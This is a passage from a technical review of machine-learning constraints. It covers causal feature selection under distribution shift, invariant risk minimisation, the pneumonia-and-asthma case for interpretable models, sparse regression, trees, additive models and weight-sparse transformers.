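Suppose the relationship between y and its effect x2 changes sign after training, so that x2 = −y + u. The two-feature predictor's error is then x1 + 1.5e − 0.5u, which has variance 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The cause-only predictor still has an error variance of 1, so leaving out x2 now lowers the error variance by 2.5, whereas before the change it raised it by 0.5.

A complete reversal is an extreme case. If x2 = ky + u in use, the two-feature predictor's error is ((1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1)/4.

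| Strength of the effect in use, k | Cause only | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0 (no link left) | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | 1 | 3.5 |

The two predictors perform equally well when the link weakens to k ≈ 0.38, so limiting the predictor to causes helps only if the link loses more than 60% of its strength. If the designer expects either no change or a complete reversal, the limited predictor is the better choice only if the chance of reversal is above one in six.

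### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this restriction on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables, mostly records about people, and the tasks included predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and who voted. Each table covered several domains, meaning groups or places that might differ, and they kept at least one domain out of training. They tested income predictions on New England after training on other parts of the United States, and unemployment predictions on people without a high-school diploma.

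They chose the causes by hand, with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A longer list of "arguably causal" features added those that could both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and those whose effect on it is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the causal list had 4 of the 25 features: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The longer list had 17, including obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. Six more features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

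In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in the training domains and in the new ones, within the margin of error. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain, except in predicting deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. For deaths in hospital, the causal models predicted the more common outcome for everyone, so they had little accuracy to lose.

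In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) used Nastl and Hardt's grouping of features in their own experiments on tabular data. They report these accuracies in their presentation of the work.

| Model and test | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, training domains | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost, new domains | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
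| Neural network, training domains | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Neural network, new domains | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

Limiting XGBoost to causal features lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points in the training domains and 7.1 points in the new ones. Supporters of the limit would have expected a smaller loss in the new domains. Using the longer list of features barely lowered accuracy, and in new domains the neural network did slightly better with that list than with all the features.

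The short lists held very few features, which explains some of this. The one for deaths in hospital held 5 of 7,491, and in seven of the 16 tasks Nastl and Hardt's causal models did little more than predict the majority label. But the pattern also held when they added features. In all five tasks with probable effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. On their own, the effects predicted barely better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones.

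Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few wrongly labelled features could have produced the result. They moved single features in and out of the lists and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set in new domains. The exception was a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, where accuracy in new schools improved after the researchers removed the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

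### Why the full feature set held up

In theory, a predictor built on the direct causes of an outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error over all changes to the other variables, however large, provided that the data include every direct cause and those causes act in the same way everywhere. That error may still be high, and another predictor may do better when the change is mild. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong, which is consistent with the break-even point in the worked example.

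They also give a reason why real shifts might do no harm. If two regions differ only in their mix of people, a 40-year-old nurse with a given education and working week has the same chance of a high income in both. The best rule for predicting income from all the features is then the same in both regions, so a model that comes close to it in one will do well in the other. Modern tree-based models often come close on tables with few features.

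Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test what the theory describes. They re-examined the study's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. In the income task, place of birth and race were on the causal list, yet their relation to income changed a great deal, while that of many features not on the list hardly changed. Either the causal labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were interfering. In both cases, a model using all the features would predict better because it could use stable features that were not on the causal list.

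Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the influence of the non-causal features changes sign, and the causal predictor performed better there. (In their equation, those features feed directly into the outcome, so they behave more like causes whose effect reverses.) The two sides agree about most of the facts. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold for ordinary tabular data, and they ask its supporters for real datasets where restricting predictors to causes helps. The reply by Machlanski and colleagues explains Nastl and Hardt's result, but it doesn't make the restriction easier to use, because a designer who picks causes from the research literature is likely to make the same mistakes.

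Reddy and colleagues blame unrecorded common causes. For example, American states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, and a table of household records may not contain those rules. Households with the same income then have different chances of receiving food stamps in different states, so even a real cause has no stable relation to the outcome. Features that aren't causes can help by supplying some of the missing information. In one simulation, the outcome rose with a cause within every environment, but fell with it in a model fitted to the pooled data. Adding a non-causal feature that carried information about the hidden factor improved predictions for new environments.

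This makes the choice of features depend on the particular shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model applied to a population with a different range of skin tones. A symptom whose appearance depends on skin tone may mislead the model in the new population, while one that looks the same in both populations is worth keeping, although neither symptom causes the cancer.

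A few labelled cases from the new population can help decide which features to keep. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the candidate models, and that with too few cases no method can reliably benefit from the better model. In the worked example, Δ is 2.5 after a complete reversal and 0.125 when k is 0.5, so the milder shift would require about 20 times as many cases. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large.

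### Training a network to find the stable patterns

A photograph has no list of features from which an expert could pick the causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find them during training. In its example, a classifier trained on pictures where most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in deserts misclassifies a cow on a beach. If 80% of cows are on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Ordinary training pools the pictures, so it can't use this difference to identify the causes.

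Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources apart as separate environments. It looks for an internal representation of the input on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. In practice, training minimises

sum over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Φ is the network, R_e is its error in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If making w slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the loss goes up. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty against ordinary accuracy, so IRM is a soft constraint. It also gives a reader less than a list of causes would, because the penalty doesn't name the patterns that the network has kept.

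Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the worked example in which x1 and e have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. When the predictor uses both variables, the best weight on the effect x2 is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. When it uses x1 alone, the best weight is 1 in both. Only the predictor that uses x1 alone has bounded error across all the environments they allow, because an intervention could make x2 arbitrarily large.

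They also built an image test, Colored MNIST, from handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A classifier that uses only shape can therefore reach 75% accuracy in all three. One that uses only colour gets 85% in training, if the two environments are the same size, and 10% in the test. Using shape instead of colour thus lowers accuracy by 10 points in training and raises it by 65 points in the test.

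IRM has a guarantee for linear models, but it requires more environments as the model gets larger, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method also depends on the unwanted correlations varying between the training environments. If every country photographed 90% of its cows on grass, the penalty would not discourage the use of grass. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) adds that a designer sees only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each, so several solutions may fit the available data.

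*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then compared IRM and seven other special methods with ordinary training. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, which include drawings and photographs of the same objects, as well as animals photographed at different sites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and gave each method the same number of tries at choosing its settings. This choice matters because a designer has no data from the new domain to tune on. Earlier papers often did not report how they chose settings.

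With that advantage gone, ordinary training did as well as any other method. It also beat the best published averages on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, though on three of them it used a large network and standard random changes to the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in the suite where the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the others, the domain mostly changes how the images look, so there may be no misleading correlation for IRM to remove.

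Later tests fit this account. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way fell to 14% accuracy, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%. On real data, the gains from IRM are small or absent. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study in which IRM barely improved on ordinary training in language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In Nastl and Hardt's tables, neither IRM nor any of four related methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could be run. With all features, Reddy and colleagues' IRM models scored 65% in new domains, against 77% for XGBoost.

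Even when a designer knows that colour is misleading, training a model to ignore it is harder than removing it from the images. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a variant of Colored MNIST with few training images. With 500 images, accuracy on the shifted test was 69.0% for ordinary training, 72.0% for IRM and 82.0% for a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. Removing colour is a hard constraint, and it helped more with the smaller training set.

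Softer constraints based on causal knowledge have a better record on real shifts in data. Anchor regression penalises errors that vary with the source of the data but keeps all the features. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applied a version of it to patients' kidney measurements and cut the squared error by around 1% in four unfamiliar intensive-care datasets and around 3% in a children's unit. *CAFE* (2026) used estimated causal links to guide which new features a program builds from US census data. Its models kept 91–95% of their performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than using the raw features.

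### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A pattern can also break because people act on the model's predictions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of the patient's features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

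The project nevertheless chose logistic regression. Another of its systems, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. Using the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they couldn't see what other patterns of this kind it had learned. Choosing a model they could inspect lowered AUC by 0.09 on that dataset.

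Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues no longer saw a loss of accuracy from using a readable model. They trained additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The additive model had an AUC of 0.854, or 0.858 with ten pairs of features added, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Gaps this small may be chance, because at the dataset's overall death rate of 11%, the test set would hold only about 470 deaths.

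The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its asthma curve showed this plainly. An expert can delete that curve or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Deleting the asthma column and retraining a neural network is less reliable, because the network could use wheezing, which is also recorded, as a substitute. The curves also revealed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, probably because these patients get more care and get it sooner. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, heart disease showed the same pattern, and the old neural network had probably learned it as well.

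Removing such a pattern may lower the test score, because the test patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care, that 20% would die at home, and that a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. The unedited model predicts 5%, which matches the records, so the hospital sends these patients home, where 20 in 100 die. If the model is edited to predict 20%, the hospital keeps them for intensive care, and 5 in 100 die. On the old records, the edited model's squared error is larger by an average of (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 per asthmatic patient.

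Limiting the predictors to causes would not have prevented this error. In those hospitals asthma did lower the death rate, through the treatment it led to, so it would count as a cause. But the pattern depends on a policy of admitting asthmatic patients, and following the model's advice would end that policy. Nastl and Hardt name this as one of two tasks where causal methods may still prove useful, but the method would have to separate the effect of asthma itself from the effect of the treatment it leads to.

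Whether to edit the model therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited version correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients now receive and does not decide who gets that care.

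## Sparse regressions, trees and additive models on tabular data

Caruana and colleagues could correct their pneumonia model because it gave each feature its own curve. Designers mostly use constraints of this kind on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. The features are usually familiar to a reader, such as age or income, so a model is easy to follow if it uses few of them or combines them simply.

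### How the lasso drops features

A linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Ordinary least squares picks the weights, or coefficients, with the lowest squared error on the training data, and it almost never sets one to exactly zero. The lasso, the best-known sparsity penalty, adds a charge for the size of the coefficients. It minimises

(1/2n) × Σ (outcome − prediction)² + λ × Σ |b_j|,

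where n is the number of cases, b_j is the coefficient of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the features are uncorrelated, and each has mean zero and variance 1, this splits into a separate problem for each feature. The lasso then minimises

½(b − β)² + λ|b|,

where β is the least-squares coefficient. Suppose β is positive. For b above zero, the slope of the expression is b − β + λ, which equals zero at b = β − λ. But if β is smaller than λ, that point lies below zero, and the expression rises in both directions from b = 0, so the minimum is at zero. Negative coefficients behave the same way in mirror image. Statisticians call the resulting rule soft thresholding:

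b = sign(β) × max(|β| − λ, 0).

The lasso therefore moves every coefficient towards zero by λ, and sets to zero any coefficient smaller than λ in magnitude. The exact zeros come from the corner in |b| at zero. Ridge regression penalises b², which has no corner, so it divides every coefficient by the same number and drops none.

Suppose three features have real effects of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and there is enough data for least squares to find them exactly. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared error that a model adds is the sum of the squared gaps between its coefficients and the real effects.

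| Real effect | Lasso with λ = 0.3 | Best subset of two features |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Added squared error | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Dropping the small effect accounts for only 0.04 of the lasso's added error. Shrinking the two effects it kept accounts for the other 0.18, and would also lead a reader of the model to underestimate the second feature's importance by more than half.

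### Best subsets and refitting

Best-subset selection, in the last column of the table, limits the number of features but not the size of their coefficients. When the features are uncorrelated, it keeps the largest least-squares coefficients unchanged and drops the rest. In this case, running the lasso and then refitting the features it selects by least squares without the penalty can give the same result.

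Correlated features make it harder to choose a subset, because the best coefficient for one feature depends on which others are in the model. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a model predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The best model with both features adds 2.12 for each unit of height, subtracts 0.94 for each unit of weight, and has a mean squared error of 0.25. With height alone, the lowest possible error is 0.42. Adding weight to that model without changing the height coefficient lowers the error only to 0.39. A program searching for the best subset therefore has to refit the model for every combination it considers, and 30 features have over a billion combinations. The lasso avoids this search because its objective is convex.

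The example also shows why a short model can be hard to understand. Weight has a negative coefficient although heavier children are usually older. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that people read a model one coefficient at a time. Someone who started with only the weight term would have a model with an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no features. They propose measures of interpretability that also account for the accuracy of these intermediate models.

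### Few large effects or many small ones

With limited data, shrinking coefficients also helps because it reduces the effect of noise. A sparse model's accuracy then depends on how the real effects are spread across the features.

Suppose a table has 400 cases and 100 uncorrelated features, and the outcome has noise of variance 4. Each least-squares coefficient then has a standard error of 0.1. In one version, four features have an effect of 0.5 and the other 96 have none. In another, all 100 have an effect of 0.1. The features explain a total variance of 1.0 in both versions. The following table gives the expected excess error of each method with the best possible penalty or cut-off.

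| Method | Four effects of 0.5 | 100 effects of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge (shrink all by the same factor) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Keep large coefficients unshrunk, drop the rest | 0.08 | 1.00 |

When a few features carry the whole signal, the sparse methods clearly do best. When the signal is spread thinly across many features, ridge does best, and selecting features without shrinking their coefficients gives an error of 1.00, the same as using no features. No single effect stands out from the noise in this case, so a cut-off keeps the coefficients that noise happened to enlarge and drops the others. Even the lasso, at the penalty that predicts best, drops about 36 of the 100 real effects.

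At its best penalty in the left-hand column, about 0.15, the lasso keeps about 14 useless features along with the four real ones. The useless features do little harm to its predictions because the lasso has shrunk their coefficients almost to zero. Refitting the selected features without the penalty would undo this shrinkage, giving the useless features larger coefficients that reflect only chance, and raise the error from 0.17 to 0.56. Someone who plans to refit should therefore use a stricter cut-off, about 0.31 in this case, which lets in a useless feature only about once in five datasets.

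### Small trees and additive curves

A decision tree can represent a risk that rises with age only after 60, which a weighted sum of the features can't. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each path ends in a leaf with a prediction. Standard programs build trees greedily. They choose the test that gives the largest immediate improvement in the predictions, split the data, and repeat in each part.

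Greedy choices can miss good trees. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open. Asking about either valve alone doesn't help, because half the machines fail whatever the answer, so a greedy program sees no reason to ask. Yet a tree with three questions and four leaves predicts every failure. Programs for optimal sparse trees, such as Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT), search for the tree that minimises

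share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

The program rules out whole groups of trees without checking each one. If λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far scores 0.15, no tree with more than 15 leaves can beat it, because the penalty for its leaves alone would exceed 0.15. The penalty has a similar effect to the lasso's. At the same λ, an extra leaf must correct at least 1% of all training cases, so the program won't add one just to correct a group that makes up 0.5% of the cases, even if the tree gets every one of them wrong.

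Small trees also approximate sums of many gradual effects poorly, because a tree with 64 leaves can make at most 64 different predictions. For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of six independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best tree with six levels of splits divides each feature once, at its midpoint, and leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained.

An additive model represents that outcome exactly. It predicts

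f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_d(x_d),

where each f is a curve that a reader can plot. (For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum gives the log-odds.) Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are a modern version. Training starts from a constant prediction. The program fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of it to the model, and does the same for the second feature and so on, going round the features many times. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives its curve. The program can then add a limited number of terms that each depend on a pair of features.

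Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* that an additive model without pairwise terms cannot represent even the product of two features. In such a model, the effect of changing x_1 is the same whatever the value of x_2, but in the product x_1 · x_2 it depends on x_2. A model with pairwise terms can represent this product but not x_1 · x_2 · x_3.

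How much accuracy an additive model loses by leaving out interactions depends on the data. If x_1 and x_2 are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the best additive approximation to their product is a constant, which explains none of the variance. If both have mean 2, the product equals 4 + 2z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1z_2, where z_1 and z_2 are the deviations from the mean, and the additive part explains eight-ninths of the variance. For a product of three such features, a model with pairwise interactions explains 98%. Many columns in real tables, such as ages, weights and prices, are always positive, which may be one reason additive models often lose so little accuracy.

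Phan and colleagues study a model that removes this limit by forming weighted mixtures of the features and then fitting a curve to each mixture. Two mixtures are enough to represent the product x_1 · x_2, which equals ¼(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(x_1 − x_2)². Phan and colleagues prove that with enough mixtures such a model can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. But a curve for some combination of age, weight and blood pressure is harder to interpret than a curve for age alone, so they add sparsity penalties to keep the mixtures simple.

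### How the interpretable methods compare

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of these methods so far, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 binary classification datasets. They tuned each method on each dataset, and limited trees to six levels of questions so that people could still read them.

In regression, EBMs had the best average rank. Next came symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, an additive model built from neural networks, and a lasso on powers and products of the features. Single trees and plain linear models did worse. The differences in raw scores between EBMs and symbolic regression, and between the lasso and ordinary linear regression, were not statistically significant, although the lasso used fewer features than ordinary linear regression.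 Since Billa and colleagues chose λ for accuracy on held-out data, the lasso result shows only that a well-chosen penalty usually does not reduce accuracy.

Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets and relatively worse on large ones. Billa and colleagues found that its formulas stayed very short however much data it had, and that more training time didn't help. They attribute this to its strict preference for short formulas. The restricted model in the sine example had the same weakness.

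In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other methods' scores overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how nearly linear it is, to predict which method would do better on it. The predictions worked in regression but hardly at all in classification, so someone with a classification problem has to try several methods.

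They then tested the regression models under a distribution shift by training on three-quarters of the range of outcomes and testing on the remaining quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and the neural additive model still ranked highest. Single trees and the lasso on powers and products fell in the ranking, while the plain lasso was less affected. A tree's predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they can't exceed the highest outcome in the training data. Powers of a feature can grow very fast outside the range of the training data.

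GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than the greedy method's and predicted almost as well, but they took roughly 100 times as long to train. This hardly matters for a bank that refits a credit score once a year, but it could rule the method out for a system that retrains every hour or has hundreds of features.

### The gap to unconstrained models

Measuring the accuracy lost to an interpretability constraint requires comparing interpretable models with unconstrained ones, not just with each other. An early estimate that is still widely cited comes from the statistician David Hand. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he showed in the 2000s that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision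 the model is used for.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all of them in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data, which still allows for a trade-off on some datasets. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, found no consistent winner either. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, although their lead has narrowed over time. Their advantage on larger datasets would be expected if additive models have higher approximation error and lower estimation error than neural networks.

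More recent competitors are harder for interpretable models to match. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including EBMs and linear models, with up to 201 settings each. It used 51 datasets, the only ones out of 1,053 from earlier benchmarks that met its standards, such as coming from a real prediction task. With tuning alone, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first. When each model could also average the predictions of its best settings, EBMs did not make the top four, which were two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two boosted-tree programs (LightGBM and CatBoost).

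On the smaller datasets, with up to 10,000 training cases, the foundation model TabPFNv2 led by a wide margin. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a very large number of other tables, then takes a new table's training cases as input and predicts from them directly. Some researchers worked on both TabArena and TabPFNv2. The result weakens one of the main arguments for simple models, that they do better when data are scarce. Pretraining on other tables apparently protects similarly against noise without limiting the model to functions that people can read.

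However, TabArena's ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. A model that always loses by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same rating as one that always loses by ten points, so an analyst has to look at the errors themselves to see how much accuracy a model loses. The benchmark also excludes data unsuited to random splits, such as records that change over time, so it does not measure performance under distribution shift.

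Averaging also makes small trees harder to read, because the average of 20 small trees is no longer a small tree. In regression, the average of 20 additive models is still an additive model, with curves that are the averages of the original curves, so EBMs can benefit from averaging without becoming harder to read.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who has helped to develop optimal sparse trees, argued in 2019 that the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She thinks simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when a table's columns are meaningful, particularly after analysts use what they learn from the simple model to improve the data. In her view, people who assume there must be a trade-off don't look for a simple model.

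Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr suggested that a simple, accurate model often exists because noisy data leave many models that predict about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one. Noise also narrows the differences in measured accuracy. Suppose a complex model gives the right answer in 94% of cases and a simple one in 90%, but chance then reverses a share r of the outcomes. The measured accuracy of a model that is right with probability a is r + a(1 − 2r). With r at 25%, the two models score 72% and 70%, so the gap has halved. With r at 40%, the gap is 0.8 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 cases, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an analyst could not reliably tell the models apart.

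Zhang (2026), in *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, makes the stronger claim that optimised sparse models can match or outperform black boxes, so that sparsity is "an asset for generalization". Zhang developed methods that find provably optimal sparse trees for predicting numbers and survival times. The results of Billa and colleagues give less support to the idea that optimisation helps, since their optimal classification trees predicted no better than greedy ones.

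Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri reached a different conclusion about economic data, in a study subtitled "The Illusion of Sparsity". They used a statistical model that could both drop predictors and shrink their coefficients, and estimated how much of each to do from datasets in macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. The data typically supported a wide range of models, many with a large number of predictors, rather than one sparse model. Economic data often look more like the 100 small effects in the worked example than the four large ones. A method that assumes sparsity can only return a short list of features, even for such data.

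Both sides describe data that many models fit almost equally well. Rudin and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a designer can choose a simple model from the set, while Giannone and colleagues see it as a reason for caution in interpreting the chosen model. If height and weight predict age almost equally well, a sparse model may keep either, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. An analyst can still use the model to predict, but should not conclude that the omitted feature is irrelevant. The disagreement about accuracy is narrower and concerns whether a particular outcome depends on a few strong features or many weak ones.

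For each dataset, Bertsimas and colleagues calculate the lowest error achievable at each level of interpretability. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost as models become more interpretable. In their main example, a linear model predicts average test scores for schools in California, with the scores scaled to a variance of 1. Using only the share of pupils who qualify for a subsidised lunch, the model has an error of 0.122. Adding district income, the share of pupils learning English, and spending per pupil lowers the error to 0.097. The best possible linear model with all ten features reaches 0.095. Using four features instead of ten therefore raises the error by 0.002, and using only one raises it by 0.027. These figures cover only linear models, so they leave out any accuracy a more flexible model might gain.

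The whole model may also not need to be sparse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, count how many features they must change to typical values to reverse a single decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan but would have approved the same applicant with an ordinary credit history, the count is one, however many features the model uses. In most of the classifiers they trained, the average was below about three. These explanations suit an applicant who wants to know why a loan was refused, but they are less useful for checking the model as a whole, because they would not show the complete curve in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern.

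### Too strong a penalty

Sparsity penalties also work inside neural networks, but too strong a penalty can do damage that refitting does not repair. *Structured sparsification of hyperelastic physics-augmented neural networks* (Kadereit, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict the stress in an elastic material from how it deforms. Earlier researchers had reduced such models to one-line formulas by setting individual weights to zero. For materials that need more parameters than a one-line formula has, the paper instead removes whole inputs and neurons. The resulting smaller network should need less computation in engineering simulations.

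Kadereit and colleagues attached a gate, a number that multiplies the signal, to every input and every neuron, and penalised the squares of the gates and the weights. This produces zeros, which a squared penalty normally does not, because the gates multiply the weights. Suppose a gate a multiplies a weight w and the network needs their product to be c. The penalty a² + w² is smallest when a and w both have size √|c|, and it then equals 2|c|, which has the same form as the lasso's penalty. Setting a gate to zero removes the whole neuron or input. After this pruning, they retrained the remaining network without the penalty to undo the shrinkage, much as an analyst refits a regression after the lasso.

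The following figures are mean squared errors on the training data for networks with one hidden layer and the simpler of two simulated materials. Errors on the test data were close to these.

| Size of final network | Pruned from a larger network | Trained at that size without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 parameters (moderate penalty) | 10^−5.0 to 10^−5.15 | 10^−4.3 |
| 12 to 14 parameters (strongest penalty) | 10^−3.35 | 10^−4.15 |

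With a moderate penalty, pruning a large network gave an error five to seven times lower than training a small one directly. The resulting networks were about the same size and neither overfitted, so pruning probably reduced optimisation error, meaning that training finds a good small network more easily when it starts from a large one.

The strongest penalty reversed the result. It left two neurons whether the network started with 16, 64 or 256, and the error was about six times that of a two-neuron network trained without the penalty. The pruned network had slightly more parameters, so size can't explain its larger error. Kadereit and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed inputs or neurons that the network needed, and retraining could adjust only what was left.

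An engineer might not need the lowest error in the table. In earlier work on the same material, a network with an error of about 10^−4 gave simulations that almost matched the correct ones. The moderately pruned network and the two-neuron network trained directly are both well below that error. The strongest penalty produced a network with an error about four times as high as that level.

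## Language models with almost all weights set to zero

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of text or code. Even a small one has millions of weights, far more than the networks that Kadereit and colleagues pruned. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They wanted to know whether a person could then trace how a model makes a particular prediction.

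The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called channels, for every token in the text so far. Each layer takes some of these numbers as input and adds its results back to the list. Attention layers copy information from one token to another. MLP layers work on one token at a time and are made of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of channels, applies a function that brings negative values to or near zero, and adds the result to other channels.

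### Superposition

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a neuron may depend on thousands of channels. Many neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or channels by representing each concept with a combination of them.

For example, suppose a network has to store three concepts in two channels. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure a concept, a later neuron multiplies each channel value by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the results. When only the first concept is present, this gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, and a neuron that turns negative sums into zero removes the two errors. When the first two concepts occur together,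 the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This method works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but someone who looks at the second channel alone can't tell what its value means.

This packing takes more nonzero weights than giving each concept its own channel. Storing the three concepts takes five nonzero weights, because only the first direction lies along a single channel, and measuring them takes another five. With separate channels, storing and measuring them would take three each. If nonzero weights are scarce and channels are plentiful, training can reach a lower loss by using separate channels. Gao and colleagues created these conditions by making their models wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant.

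### Keeping one weight in a thousand

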